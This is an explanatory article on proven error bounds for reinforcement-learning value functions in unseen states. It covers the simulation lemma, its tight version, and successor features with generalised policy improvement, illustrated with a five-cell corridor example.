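# Error bounds for learned value functions in unseen states

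## What is a value function, and what is an unseen state?

Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning in which a program, called the agent, learns by trial and error to collect reward. Many of its methods use a value function, which predicts how much reward the agent will collect from a given situation, or state, onwards. The agent learns this function from states it has encountered, but often has to use it in unseen states, such as a hallway a robot has never driven through or a game position that never came up in training. An error bound for an unseen state is a proven limit on how far the prediction can be from the true value. Every such proof needs assumptions about the task, the data or the learned function, and ordinary training of a deep neural network does not ensure that those assumptions hold.

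### States, rewards and values

The usual formal model is the Markov decision process (MDP). As Barreto, Dabney and colleagues (2016), in *Successor Features for Transfer in Reinforcement Learning*, set it out, an MDP has a set of states (the situations the agent can be in), a set of actions, a probability p(s′ | s, a) of landing in state s′ after action a in state s, a reward for each transition, and a discount factor γ, which is at least 0 and below 1. A policy, written π, is the rule by which the agent chooses an action in each state. The return adds up the rewards and multiplies each later one by a further γ:

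G = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

If rewards lie between 0 and 1, the return cannot exceed 1/(1−γ), which is 10 at γ = 0.9 and 100 at γ = 0.99. This bound is called the effective horizon and is roughly the number of future steps whose rewards contribute noticeably to the return.

The state value V(s) is the expected return of an agent that starts in s and follows the policy π. The action value Q(s, a) is the expected return if the agent first takes action a, even if π would have chosen another, and then follows π. The true values of both depend on π.

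A tiny world from Murphy (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning*, makes this concrete. Laid on its side it is a corridor of five cells, L, A, B, C and R, in which the agent steps left or right. The episode ends at L or at R. Stepping into R pays 1 and every other step pays 0. With γ = 0.9 and the policy "always step right", the values are:

| State | V | Q, first step left | Q, first step right |
|---|---|---|---|
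| L (end) | 0 | – | – |
| A | 0.81 | 0 | 0.81 |
| B | 0.9 | 0.729 | 0.9 |
| C | 1 | 0.81 | 1 |
| R (end) | 0 | – | – |

The reward comes one step after C, two steps after B, and three steps after A. R has value 0 because the reward belongs to the step into R, and nothing follows R.

Each value in the table equals the immediate reward plus the discounted value of the next state. For a policy that picks one action per state, this is the Bellman equation:

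V(s) = r(s, π(s)) + γ Σ p(s′ | s, π(s)) V(s′), summed over the next states s′.

Each state has one such equation, and *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026) notes that the true value function is the only function that satisfies all of them. The solution is unique only when every equation is included. Suppose the agent always started in B and stepped right, so that its log contained transitions from B and C but none from A. The equations for B and C would still give 0.9 and 1, but without the equation for A, a value of 40 at A would be consistent with the log. If B were the missing state instead, an error in its value would also affect A, because V(A) = 0.9 × V(B). Training one estimate on another, which is called bootstrapping, passes errors along in this way.

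### A table and a fitted function

The value the agent learns at A depends on how it stores its values. The simplest method is a table with one entry for each state and action, where updating one entry doesn't change the others. Murphy traces Q-learning, a standard table-based method, through the corridor, starting with a table of zeros. After the first episode, only the entry for stepping right from C has changed, to 1. The second episode raises the corresponding entry for B to 0.9, and the third raises A's to 0.81. The entry for stepping left from A is still 0. For the first four episodes, that 0 is just the initial setting. In the fifth, the agent steps left from A for the first time and receives no reward, so the 0 now reflects experience. Because the entry is 0 in both cases, only a count of visits would show whether the action had been tried.

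Tables are impractical when states are camera images, because almost no image recurs. The agent instead fits a function with adjustable parameters, such as a neural network, which returns a number for every input. If the corridor's cells are numbered 0 to 4, so that A is 1, B is 2 and C is 3, the straight line through the true values at B and C is 0.7 + 0.1x, where x is the cell number. At A the line gives 0.8, and the true value is 0.81, so the line appears to generalise.

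But adding the term c(x − 2)(x − 3) to that line gives a curve that still fits the data perfectly for every c, because the term is zero at B and at C. The prediction at A becomes 0.8 + 2c, which is 0 when c = −0.4 and 20.8 when c = 10. The data therefore don't determine the prediction at A. The person who picked the fitting method chose a straight line, and it worked because the true values happen to lie close to a line. The output doesn't show that the 0.8 is a guess while the 0.9 was fitted to data.

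### On-policy, off-policy and unreachable states

A state can be unseen for different reasons. *Measuring and Characterizing Generalization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Witty, Lee et al., 2018) sorts states by how the agent could reach them. On-policy states are those the trained agent enters with probability above a small threshold α when it follows its policy from its usual start. Off-policy states are those that some other policy would enter with probability above α, but the agent's own policy would not. The remaining states are unreachable.

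If the corridor agent starts in B and always steps right, then B, C and R are on-policy and A and L are off-policy. *Explore-Go* (Weltevrede, Spaan and colleagues, 2024) illustrates unreachable states by changing the background colour, and the same change works here. Suppose the corridor has grey walls throughout training, and we then start the agent in a corridor with blue walls. No action changes the wall colour, so the agent can't reach "A with blue walls" from any training start. The true value of that state is still 0.81, because wall colour affects neither movement nor reward.

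Witty and colleagues consider only states for which the task's transition probabilities are defined, which excludes screens of random pixels. They treat a change to the transition probabilities themselves as transfer to another task.

They attach a kind of performance to each class of states: repetition for on-policy states, interpolation for off-policy states, extrapolation for unreachable ones. In each case the agent has to meet two conditions. Its value estimate must lie within δ of the true value of its policy, and that true value must lie within β of the best achievable. (Their own deep network, trained on a version of the Atari game Amidar, overestimated values in off-policy and unreachable states alike.)

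The names come from curve fitting, where interpolation means prediction between data points and extrapolation means prediction beyond them. The correspondence is loose because an off-policy state may be in the training data, since agents explore at random during training and earlier versions of the policy visited other states. Witty and colleagues point out that a table-based agent that had explored every reachable state could pass their interpolation test to any accuracy without being able to generalise. They accept this because an outside evaluator often has the environment but not the training logs, and can work out which states are reachable from the environment alone.

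### Unseen, unreachable and far away

Whether a state is unseen depends on the data set, and whether it is unreachable depends on the environment and its starting states. Its distance from the data depends on the choice of distance measure. A state can easily be unseen without being unreachable or far from the data.

Even an on-policy state can be unseen. If the agent enters some state in one episode out of a thousand, a log of 500 independent episodes misses it with probability 0.999⁵⁰⁰, about 61%. More data or exploration can fix this, but neither helps with unreachable states. *Training on Irrelevant States Implies Data Augmentation* (2024) makes this distinction, under which only the unreachable case requires generalisation to states that the agent can never encounter in training. Weltevrede and colleagues observe that an agent may respond correctly in every reachable state while its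 generalisation to unreachable tasks "can be arbitrarily bad".

A state can be unreachable even if the world has not changed. In the setting of Weltevrede and colleagues, the training and test starts come from the same distribution, with some wall colours drawn at random for training and another for the test. *Breaking Habits* (2025) similarly distinguishes other trajectories within the same environment from environments with different rewards, observations or dynamics. Cell A is in the first category because it is one step off the usual path.

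Distance is the hardest of the three to define. Blue A has the same position as grey A but differs from it in every wall pixel. A common attempt at a neutral definition counts a prediction as extrapolation when its input lies outside the convex hull of the data, which is the set of all weighted averages of data points. *Learning in High Dimension Always Amounts to Extrapolation* (Balestriero, Pesenti and LeCun, 2021) argues that nearly everything is extrapolation by this definition. For points spread evenly in a ball of d dimensions, a new point falls inside the hull with high probability only when the number of samples exceeds roughly 2^(d/2)/d, which is about 11 trillion at d = 100. The pattern is similar for real images. With only 30 of the 512 features that a pretrained network computes, the hull of the training set contained 14% of the test images of handwritten digits and 1% of those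 from ImageNet, a large photo collection.

A state outside the convex hull of the training data can still be close to it. *Deep Learning Generalization and the Convex Hull of Training Sets* (2021) found that every test image fell outside the hull, at distances ranging from 1% to 27% of the hull's diameter and averaging 10%. A state inside the hull can also be far from every data point, such as one in the middle of a very long corridor with data only from its two ends. The paper measured images used for classification, not value functions, but the geometry applies to any function that takes images as input. Hull membership alone is therefore weak evidence about the size of an error.

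### Average and worst-case error

Suppose now that the learned value is wrong in some states and right in others. One way to summarise this is the average error, Σ μ(s) |V̂(s) − V(s)|, where V̂ is the learned function and μ(s) is the weight of state s, usually its share of the training data. The other is the worst-case error, the largest |V̂(s) − V(s)| over all states, also known as the uniform or sup-norm error. (For Q, the maximum runs over actions too.)

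Suppose 1,000 states have equal shares of the training data, and a learned value function has an error of 0.01 in 999 of them and 5 in the last. The average error is about 0.015 and the worst-case error is 5. If the agent later follows a policy that spends 40% of its time in the high-error state, the average error weighted by time spent in each state is about 2, more than a hundred times the training average. If the high-error state were missing from the training data, the training average would be 0.01 whether the error there was 5 or 5,000.

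A small average does limit the error at a single state, to a degree. No one term of the sum can exceed the whole, so

|V̂(s) − V(s)| ≤ (average error) / μ(s).

For a state that makes up a thousandth of the data, the error bound is 0.015/0.001 = 15. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, γ is 0.9 and predictions stay within the possible range, no error can exceed 10, so a bound of 15 adds no information. For a state absent from the data, the formula divides by zero and gives no bound.

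The classical theory mostly works with worst-case error. Murphy shows that one sweep of value iteration, which updates every state from a known model of the task, shrinks this error by at least the factor γ. The transfer guarantee of Barreto and colleagues assumes an error of at most ε for every state and action. Fitting methods usually target a weaker measure of error. *Analyzing Approximate Value Iteration Algorithms* (2017) notes that uniform accuracy over all states may be out of reach in large problems, and that many applications minimise average absolute or squared error instead. A low training loss is therefore not enough to apply a theorem that assumes a worst-case error of ε.

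### Two sources of error

Often the task changes as well. Call the task on which the agent learned its values the source task, and the one on which it uses them the target task. Fix a policy π and a state s. Let V_S(s) be the true value of π on the source task and V_T(s) its true value on the target task. Adding and subtracting V_S(s) gives

V̂(s) − V_T(s) = [V̂(s) − V_S(s)] + [V_S(s) − V_T(s)],

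and since the absolute value of a sum never exceeds the sum of the absolute values,

|V̂(s) − V_T(s)| ≤ |V̂(s) − V_S(s)| + |V_S(s) − V_T(s)|.

The first term on the right is the estimation error and the second is the task-shift error. An older analysis, *Transfer from Multiple MDPs* (2011), separates the error due to the limits of the function class from the error due to the finite sample, and adds a transfer error for the use of other tasks' data. Here, estimation error includes the first two.

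Halving the reward at R in the corridor lowers the true target value at A from 0.81 to 0.405. The straight line predicted 0.8, so the estimation error is 0.01, the task-shift error is 0.405 and the bound is 0.415. The actual error is 0.395, slightly below the bound, because the two errors have opposite signs. If the reward keeps its original value and the walls are painted blue instead, the task-shift error is zero. If a network then outputs 3 for A, the whole error of 2.19 is estimation error.

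The policy has to stay the same throughout. If an agent uses the learned values to pick new actions, it follows a new policy, and the difference between the two policies' values adds to the estimation error.

The task-shift error depends on the two MDPs and the policy but not on V̂, so it can be bounded even if the agent never visited s. *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma* (2024) derives a bound from how much the two tasks' rewards and transitions differ, and this bound is zero when they agree. Similarity between the tasks cannot make up for a bad estimate, because by the triangle inequality the total error is at least the estimation error minus the task-shift error. If the estimation error can be arbitrarily large, the total error can be too.

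The estimation error at an unseen state has no automatic bound. The curves in the example all fitted B and C exactly, but they predicted 0.8 + 2c at A, where c could be any number. Clipping predictions to the range of possible values limits the error to 10 when rewards are between 0 and 1 and γ = 0.9, but numbers drawn at random from that range would have the same limit. A tighter bound requires an assumption that relates the unseen state to seen ones, such as a limit on how fast both the true and learned values can change between neighbouring states.

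## How much can values change when rewards or transitions change?

The simulation lemma gives the classical bound on the task-shift error |V_T(s) − V_S(s)|. It requires limits on how much the two tasks' rewards and transitions differ, including in unseen states.

### The simulation lemma

The two tasks share their states, actions and discount factor, all rewards lie between 0 and 1, and the agent follows the same policy π in both. Write r_S(s) and r_T(s) for the expected immediate reward of π in state s, and P_S(s′ | s) and P_T(s′ | s) for the probability that the next state is s′. Two numbers measure how far apart the tasks are:

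ε_R = the largest |r_T(s) − r_S(s)| over all states s

ε_T = the largest Σ |P_T(s′ | s) − P_S(s′ | s)| over all states s, summed over the next states s′

The subscript T stands for transitions in ε_T and for target in V_T. Probability that moves from one next state to another counts twice in ε_T, once as a decrease and once as an increase, so ε_T can be at most 2. If the corridor agent's steps fail 1% of the time on the target task, leaving it in place, ε_T is 0.02.

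The simulation lemma states that, for every state s,

|V_T(s) − V_S(s)| ≤ ε_R/(1−γ) + γε_T/(2(1−γ)²).

Kearns and Singh (2002), in *Near-Optimal Reinforcement Learning in Polynomial Time*, proved the original simulation lemma for an agent that explores an unknown world and builds a model of it from counts. The lemma gives how accurate the model must be to simulate the world, meaning that every policy earns nearly the same return in both. Their condition limited the error of each transition probability, and the allowed error was inversely proportional to the square of the number of states. Later versions limit the total error of each next-state distribution instead, which removes the number of states from the formula.

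The proof starts from the Bellman equations of the two tasks. Subtract one from the other, then add and subtract γ Σ P_T(s′ | s) V_S(s′):

V_T(s) − V_S(s) = [r_T(s) − r_S(s)] + γ Σ [P_T(s′ | s) − P_S(s′ | s)] V_S(s′) + γ Σ P_T(s′ | s) [V_T(s′) − V_S(s′)].

Let D be the largest value difference in any state. The reward bracket is at most ε_R in size. The last sum is an average of value differences, so multiplying it by γ gives at most γD.

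The middle sum needs a small trick. P_T and P_S each add up to 1, so their differences add up to 0, and subtracting the same constant from every V_S(s′) leaves the sum unchanged. Since V_S lies between 0 and 1/(1−γ), subtracting the midpoint leaves numbers no larger than 1/(2(1−γ)) in size. The middle part is therefore at most γε_T/(2(1−γ)), and

D ≤ ε_R + γε_T/(2(1−γ)) + γD.

Moving γD to the left side and dividing by 1−γ gives the lemma. Versions that skip the midpoint step, such as the one Agarwal, Jiang and colleagues (2022) prove in *Reinforcement Learning: Theory and Algorithms*, have a transition term twice as large.

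### Why transition errors cost more

Both terms contain a factor 1/(1−γ) because the mismatch can recur at every step, and roughly 1/(1−γ) steps count. A single wrong reward changes the value by at most ε_R. A wrong transition can have a larger effect because it puts the agent in a different state, which may give no reward for the rest of the run where the intended state would have given 1 at every step. Each unit of misdirected probability can therefore change the value by as much as 1/(1−γ), which gives the transition term its second such factor. Going from γ = 0.9 to γ = 0.99 raises the reward term from 0.1 to 1 when ε_R = 0.01, and the transition term from 0.9 to 99 when ε_T = 0.02.

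The transition part of the bound grows linearly with the horizon H, rather than quadratically, when an early error can't reduce the total reward by much. *Predict the Reward, Not the World* (2026) considers tasks that give a single reward, between 0 and 1, after H steps. A wrong transition at any step can therefore lose the agent at most 1 in total. The transition part of the bound is then min{1, Hε}, where ε is an upper bound on the probability assigned to the wrong next states at each step.

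### The tight bound

With γ = 0.99, ε_R = 0 and ε_T = 0.02, the simulation lemma allows a difference of 99. No value on such a task can exceed 100, so the bound is nearly vacuous, even though only 1% of the probability has moved at each step. Lobel and Parr, in *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma*, trace the looseness to the recursion in the proof. The inequality for D adds a fresh transition error at every step as if no probability had been misdirected earlier, so after enough steps the total misdirected probability it counts exceeds 1.

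Their own proof follows the overlap between the two distributions over states. The overlap of distributions p and q is Σ min(p(s), q(s)), which equals 1 minus half of Σ |p(s) − q(s)|. Run π on both tasks from the same state. The overlap starts at 1, and in each step at least a share 1 − ε_T/2 of it survives, so after t steps it is at least (1 − ε_T/2)^t. On the overlapping part the rewards differ by at most ε_R. On the rest, the worst case is that one task pays 1 and the other pays 0. The expected rewards at step t therefore differ by at most 1 − (1−ε_R)(1−ε_T/2)^t. Weighting these differences by γ^t and adding them up gives

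|V_T(s) − V_S(s)| ≤ 1/(1−γ) − (1−ε_R)/(1 − γ(1−ε_T/2)).

In the example this is 100 − 1/(1 − 0.99 × 0.99), or about 49.75, half the older figure.

This is the smallest possible bound that depends only on γ, ε_R and ε_T, because a pair of two-state tasks reaches it exactly. In the first task, state 1 gives a reward of 1, state 2 gives 0, and the agent stays forever in the state where it starts, so state 1 has value 1/(1−γ). The second task is the same except that state 1 gives 1 − ε_R and the agent moves from it to state 2 with probability ε_T/2 at each step. In the example, state 1 has value 100 in the first task and about 50.25 in the second. The chance of moving to state 2 acts like a lower discount factor, because it adds a chance at each step that the rewards stop permanently.

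For γ = 0.99 and ε_R = 0, the two bounds compare as follows:

| Probability misdirected per step | ε_T | Older bound | Tight bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 0.0002 | 0.99 | 0.98 |
| 0.1% | 0.002 | 9.9 | 9.0 |
| 1% | 0.02 | 99 | 49.75 |
| 10% | 0.2 | 990 | 90.8 |
| 100% | 2 | 9,900 | 99 |

The last tight value is 99 rather than 100 because the immediate reward is the same on both tasks. The two bounds nearly agree when ε_T is far below 1 − γ, and Lobel and Parr show that the older, squared-horizon bound is the linear approximation to theirs around zero mismatch. That may be why squared-horizon bounds remain in use. *Latent Action Policies from Suboptimal Data* (2026), for example, applies one to a maze whose teleporters send the agent to random exits.

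A tight bound can still be large. When γ = 0.999 and 1% of the transition probability goes to the wrong states at each step, the bound is about 909 out of a possible 1,000.

ε_T also ignores how far apart the next states are. If a robot arm moves without any randomness and lands one millimetre further along on the target task, the two next-state distributions don't overlap, so ε_T is 2. For such deterministic tasks, *On Training in Imagination* (2026) uses the distance between the two next states instead. The bound multiplies that distance by a factor proportional to 1/((1−γ)(1−γk)), where k is the most that one step under the policy can stretch a gap between two states. At k = 1 this factor is the squared horizon again. It is much smaller if steps shrink gaps, and there is no bound once γk reaches 1.

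### Only the states the policy visits count

The proof of the lemma discards information when it replaces the actual differences with their maxima. Keeping them gives an exact result. Define the one-step mismatch in state s as

g(s) = r_T(s) − r_S(s) + γ Σ [P_T(s′ | s) − P_S(s′ | s)] V_S(s′).

The equation at the start of the proof becomes

V_T(s) − V_S(s) = g(s) + γ Σ P_T(s′ | s) [V_T(s′) − V_S(s′)].

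This is a Bellman equation on the target task, with g in the place of the reward and the value difference in the place of the value. Its only solution is the expected discounted sum of g:

V_T(s) − V_S(s) = E[g(s₀) + γg(s₁) + γ²g(s₂) + …],

where s₀ = s and the later states are those that π visits on the target task. Agarwal and colleagues write the identity in matrix form for tasks with equal rewards, and *Model-Advantage and Value-Aware Models for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2021) includes the reward difference.

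In the corridor with γ = 0.9, suppose the floor at B becomes slippery, so that a step right from B fails with probability 0.2 and leaves the agent in B. The mismatch is zero at A and C. At B it is 0.9 × (−0.2 × 1 + 0.2 × 0.9) = −0.018, because the agent sometimes ends up in a cell worth 0.9 instead of one worth 1. Starting from B, the discounted number of visits to B is 1/(1 − 0.9 × 0.2), about 1.22, so the value of B falls by 0.022, from 0.9 to 0.878. Since ε_T is 0.4 here, the simulation lemma bounds the change at 18 and the tight bound is 6.4, although no true value in the corridor exceeds 1. Both bounds are much larger than the actual change because they also cover slips into a state with value zero.

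A mismatch in a state that π never reaches on the target task has no effect. If a step left from C dropped the agent into a pit, the values of "always step right" would stay the same. A change at A would not affect the value at B either. Several analyses build this into their assumptions. *Off-policy evaluation for MDPs with unknown structure* (2015) requires the two tasks to be close only under the policy being evaluated. *Reward-Free Curricula for Training Robust World Models* (2023) replaces the maximum transition error with an average over the states and actions that the policy visits in the learned model, and *Generative OOD-regularized Model-based Policy Optimization* (2026) also averages model error over the policy's visits there. These two papers can use visits in the model instead of the real task because the identity also holds with the tasks swapped. The sum is then over states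 visited on the source task, with V_T in place of V_S.

Which version to use depends on which quantities are available. Xu, Zhou and colleagues (2022), in *Relative Policy-Transition Optimization for Fast Policy Transfer*, consider a source simulator that is easy to sample and a target environment that is harder to sample. They point out that the simulator can supply accurate values for π, and a few runs on the target are then enough to estimate the gap. Each step of a run contributes the reward plus the discounted source value of the next state, minus the source value of the current state and action. The discounted sum of these differences estimates V_T − V_S at the start of the run, without any value function for the target.

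The identity also explains why training a policy inside a learned simulator is risky. In *Theoretical Foundations and Effective Algorithms for Policy-Aware Simulator Learning*, Dann, Mansour and Mohri (2026) note that a simulator can be 99% accurate on average and still fail on one transition that a policy learns to visit repeatedly. They prove that finding the policy with the largest gap is a reinforcement learning problem in which the one-step error is the reward. They train the simulator against such worst-case policies, because the usual training minimises average prediction error rather than the errors a policy can exploit. In their experiments, this reduced prediction error in the regions that mattered for the policies by a factor of 1.5 to 2.2.

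Other refinements use the fact that V_S often varies little among the possible next states, as it did between B and C. *Model-based RL as a Minimalist Approach to Horizon-Free and Second-Order Bounds* (2024) replaces the full possible range of the next state's value with its variance. *Towards More Efficient, Robust, Instance-adaptive, and Generalizable Sequential Decision making* (2025) uses the same idea to obtain performance guarantees that grow only logarithmically with the number of steps and tighten when the policy's return varies little.

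A simpler case in Agarwal and colleagues shows where the improvement comes from. Suppose the model's transition probabilities are averages over N samples of every state and action. A direct argument bounds the error of the optimal values by a multiple of 1/((1−γ)²√N). But the variances of the next state's value along a path, suitably discounted, add up to the variance of the return, which is at most 1/(1−γ)², so they can't be large at every step. Using this, they reduce the leading factor from 1/(1−γ)² to 1/(1−γ)^1.5, which at γ = 0.99 is a reduction from 10,000 to 1,000. This result requires samples of every state and action, so there are no unseen states.

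### The mismatch has to be known in unseen states

For a prediction at an unseen state s, the sum in the identity starts with g(s) at full weight. If the logs from the two tasks never include s, they contain no data on the reward or transition difference there. ε_R and ε_T can't be computed from these logs either, because they are maxima over all states and the maximum over the logged states is only a lower bound. *A Survey on Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (Luo, Xu and colleagues, 2022) lists as a limitation of the lemma that the largest model error over all states and actions is hard to assess in practice.

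An engineer can sometimes know what changed without visiting any states. One who edits the reward formula knows ε_R in every state, and one who only repaints the walls knows that movement is unaffected. Without such knowledge, the difference at s has to be inferred from an assumption, such as that nearby states have similar rewards and transitions.

Luo and colleagues avoid the maximum in a second version of the lemma, which uses the average model error over the training distribution plus a term for how far π departs from the policy that collected the data. Both terms still include the squared horizon, now multiplied by the square root of an error. With rewards up to 1 and γ = 0.99, the policy term alone is 2√2/(1−γ)² × √ε_π, where ε_π is the largest Kullback–Leibler divergence (a standard measure of the difference between two distributions) between the two policies in any state. This term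 exceeds 100, the largest possible value, when ε_π exceeds 0.0000125. The result also applies to the policy's overall return, not its value in each state.

Kearns and Singh handled this problem in 2002 without estimating values in unfamiliar states. Their algorithm counts a state as known only after the agent has tried every action there many times. It then plans in a reduced model where every transition to an unknown state leads to a single absorbing state with zero reward. They apply the simulation lemma only to this reduced model. Because rewards are never negative, a policy's return in the exact reduced model is a lower bound on its return in the real world. They also prove that either some policy in the reduced model is nearly optimal in the real world, or some policy has a good chance of reaching an unknown state soon. This is a strong guarantee for an agent that is free to explore,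 but an agent that must act on a fixed data set gets only the lower bound.

A recent alternative assumes that the mismatch has a simple form. *One-Step Bellman Alignment Enables Provably Efficient Transfer in Online RL* (2026) reweights the source data so that the tasks differ only in their one-step rewards. It then assumes that this difference belongs to a simpler class of functions than the target's values, so a small amount of target data is enough to fit it. The assumption concerns single steps because differences in multi-step values may be arbitrarily complex even when the one-step differences are simple. Whether the fitted correction holds in an unseen state depends on whether the true correction belongs to the chosen class.

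### From a fixed policy to the best one

So far the policy has stayed the same. In practice an agent often takes the policy that was optimal on the source task, π_S, and uses it on the target task, where a different policy, π_T, would be optimal. Let b be a bound on the task-shift error that holds for both policies. Writing the policy as a superscript, the loss in any state is

V_T^{π_T} − V_T^{π_S} = [V_T^{π_T} − V_S^{π_T}] + [V_S^{π_T} − V_S^{π_S}] + [V_S^{π_S} − V_T^{π_S}].

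The middle bracket can't be positive, because π_S is the best policy on the source task. Each outer bracket compares one policy's values on the two tasks, so it is at most b. The loss is therefore at most 2b. *Exploration and Experimentation with a Misspecified Simulator* (2026) uses the same argument for a policy that is optimal in an inaccurate simulator.

The factor of two allows for errors in opposite directions. Suppose two policies are worth 60 and 59 on the source task and b is 5. On the target task the first may fall to 55 and the second rise to 64, so an agent that keeps the first gets 9 less than it would with the second. If the better policy had led by more than 10 on the source task, it would have stayed better on the target task. *Predict the Reward, Not the World* proves the corresponding result for choosing among candidates by estimated value. The chosen candidate's true value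 is below the best candidate's by at most twice the largest estimation error, and if the best candidate's true value leads by more than that, it is the one chosen.

With γ = 0.99 and ε_T = 0.02, even the tight bound allows a loss of 99.5 out of 100. Because b has to cover both policies, the tasks have to agree closely along the path of π_T as well as along the path of π_S, and π_T may lead through states that the agent has never seen on either task. *Robust Successor Features* (2026) extends the value-gap bound to an agent that can choose among policies from several source tasks, when transitions differ as well as rewards.

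## What can values learned on old tasks guarantee on a new one?

Suppose an agent has learned good policies for several old tasks and then gets a new one in the same environment, with different rewards. It can estimate each old policy's value under the new rewards without further training, then choose the action with the highest estimated value under any of those policies. Barreto and colleagues proved a limit on how far the resulting policy falls short of the best one. The limit depends on the distance from the new task to the nearest old one and on ε, an upper bound on the error in the old policies' estimated values. Their proof assumes that ε holds in every state, including those absent from the training data.

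### Successor features

The method describes each transition by a short list of numbers, its features φ(s, a, s′), and assumes that the reward is a weighted sum of them:

r(s, a, s′) = φ(s, a, s′) · w.

The features are the same on every task, and the weights w define the task. In the corridor, let the first feature be 1 for a step into R and the second be 1 for a step into L. Each feature is 0 otherwise. The original task has w = (1, 0). Halving the reward at R gives w = (0.5, 0), and moving the original reward to L gives w = (0, 1).

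The successor features of a policy π are the expected discounted sum of the features along its path:

ψ^π(s, a) = E[φ₀ + γφ₁ + γ²φ₂ + …],

where φ₀ belongs to the transition that follows action a in state s. The weights are constant, so they can move outside the sum, which gives

Q^π(s, a) = ψ^π(s, a) · w.

For "always step right" with γ = 0.9, the successor features of stepping right from A are (0.81, 0). The value is 0.81 on the original task, 0.405 after the reward at R halves, and 0 if only L gives a reward. To compute the new values, the agent needs the new weights but no new experience. For a fixed policy, successor features remove the task-shift error due to reward changes, leaving estimation error in ψ and w.

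With one feature per state, ψ becomes a table of expected discounted visits, known as the successor representation. Multiplying each state's visits by its reward and summing the results gives the policy's value under any reward function (Di Ventura, Kleuker and colleagues, 2025, *A Unified Framework for Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning*).

Successor features, ψ, satisfy a Bellman equation with the features in place of the reward, so the usual methods for learning values can also learn ψ. But a log with no transitions from state A leaves both the value and ψ at A undetermined.

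Any single reward function can be written as a weighted sum of features, since the reward itself can be the only feature. The assumption becomes restrictive when the same few features have to express the rewards of many tasks.

### Choosing among old policies

Let Q̃ᵢ(s, a) be the agent's estimate of what old policy πᵢ is worth on the new task. Generalised policy improvement (GPI) picks the action with the highest estimate under any old policy:

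π(s) = the action a that maximises maxᵢ Q̃ᵢ(s, a).

The agent repeats this choice in every state, so it can switch between old policies and do better than any one of them. Suppose the corridor now gives a reward of 1 at both ends, and the old policies are "always step right" and "always step left". The first policy is worth 0.81 from A and 1 from C, and the second is worth 1 from A and 0.81 from C. With GPI, the agent goes to the nearer end and gets 1 from either cell.

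Theorem 1 of Barreto and colleagues covers estimates that are slightly wrong. If every Q̃ᵢ is within ε of the true value for all states and actions, then for every state and action

Q^π(s, a) ≥ maxᵢ Q^{πᵢ}(s, a) − 2ε/(1−γ).

For the proof, let Q_max be the highest true value among the old policies and Q̃_max the highest estimate. These differ by at most ε. Suppose the agent takes action a in state s, moves to s′ and there receives a final reward equal to Q̃_max for the GPI action. The GPI action maximises Q̃_max, so this reward is at least the value of any old policy from s′, minus ε. The discounted total is then at least Q_max(s, a) − γε, and therefore at least Q̃_max(s, a) − (1+γ)ε.

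If the agent follows the GPI policy for one more step before receiving Q̃_max in place of the remaining rewards, its expected return falls by at most γ times the bound on the previous step's loss. If it follows the policy forever, its return comes only from the policy's rewards, and the total loss relative to Q̃_max is at most (1+γ)ε/(1−γ). Q̃_max can itself be up to ε below Q_max, so the GPI policy's value is at most 2ε/(1−γ) below Q_max.

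Theorem 2 compares GPI with the best possible policy on the new task. Let wᵢ be the new task's weights, and let πⱼ be an optimal policy for the old task with weights wⱼ. By the simulation lemma with equal transitions, reusing πⱼ on the new task loses at most 2δ/(1−γ), where δ is the largest difference between the two tasks' rewards. That difference is φ · (wᵢ − wⱼ), which is at most φ_max‖wᵢ − wⱼ‖, where φ_max is the length of the longest feature vector. GPI falls at most 2ε/(1−γ) below πⱼ. Adding the two losses and choosing the nearest old task gives

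Q*(s, a) − Q^π(s, a) ≤ 2/(1−γ) · (φ_max · minⱼ ‖wᵢ − wⱼ‖ + ε),

where Q* is the value of an optimal policy on the new task.

A finite library of policies can therefore come with a guarantee for infinitely many tasks, as long as each task is close to one that a policy in the library was learned on. But the number of policies needed grows quickly with the number of features. If each weight lies between 0 and 1, placing old tasks on a regular grid so that every new task is within 0.1 of an old one takes 64 policies for two features and 10,000 for four.

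The distance term can also make the bound looser than necessary. Doubling every reward leaves the optimal policy unchanged, but moves the task's weight vector by a distance equal to its original length. Since πⱼ is optimal for every positive multiple of wⱼ, the minimum can also include these multiples.

### How small ε has to be

Take rewards between 0 and 1, γ = 0.95 and φ_max = 1. No policy can then lose more than 20, and the factor 2/(1−γ) is 40. If the nearest old task is at distance 0.1, the bound depends on ε as follows:

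| ε | Bound on the loss | Largest possible loss |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4 | 20 |
| 0.05 | 6 | 20 |
| 0.4 | 20 | 20 |
| 0.5 | 24 | 20 |

At ε = 0.5 the bound is vacuous, even though an error of 0.5 is only 2.5% of the range of possible values and many practitioners would be happy with a network that accurate.

The largest possible loss is 1/(1−γ), so the bound is informative only if φ_max times the task distance, plus ε, is below 1/2, which is half of the largest one-step reward. This threshold doesn't depend on γ, even though values can reach 20 at γ = 0.95 and 100 at γ = 0.99.

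Errors in the weights w also count towards ε. With γ = 0.95 and φ_max = 1, ψ can have length 20, so an error of 0.01 in w can change a value by 0.2, which adds 8 to the bound. The value changes by this much when the reward estimate is off by 0.01 in the same direction at every step.

### The theorem assumes ε in every state

The condition on ε covers every state, action and old policy. Given such an ε, the theorem extends the guarantee to new reward functions before the agent learns on them. But it gives no way to find ε for a neural network in states outside the training data.

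Training doesn't give a value for ε either. Barreto and colleagues fit ψ by minimising an average squared error over the transitions the agent has collected, using a target that contains an estimate of ψ. Samples alone can't put a guaranteed bound on the largest error of an unrestricted network.

In the corridor task that pays 1 at R and nothing at L, suppose the log contains no transition from A. The agent's values for "always step right" are exact. Its values for "always step left" are also exact, except that it estimates the value of stepping left from A as 2 when the true value is 0. At A, the agent follows the highest estimate, so it steps left and earns nothing. It could have earned 0.81 by following "always step right". One overestimate is enough to cause this, and each policy added to the library brings more estimates that could be too high.

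With ε = 2 and γ = 0.9, the theorem bounds the loss at 40 in every state, although no value in the corridor exceeds 1. An agent that starts in B loses nothing, because it steps right and never reaches A. The bound for B is still 40 because the theorem uses one ε for all states.

Barreto and colleagues acknowledge that overestimates can mislead GPI. Their algorithm keeps updating the successor features of whichever old policy determined the chosen action, so that an overestimate does not last indefinitely. This correction happens only after the agent has acted on the error, so it does not protect the agent on its first visit to a state.

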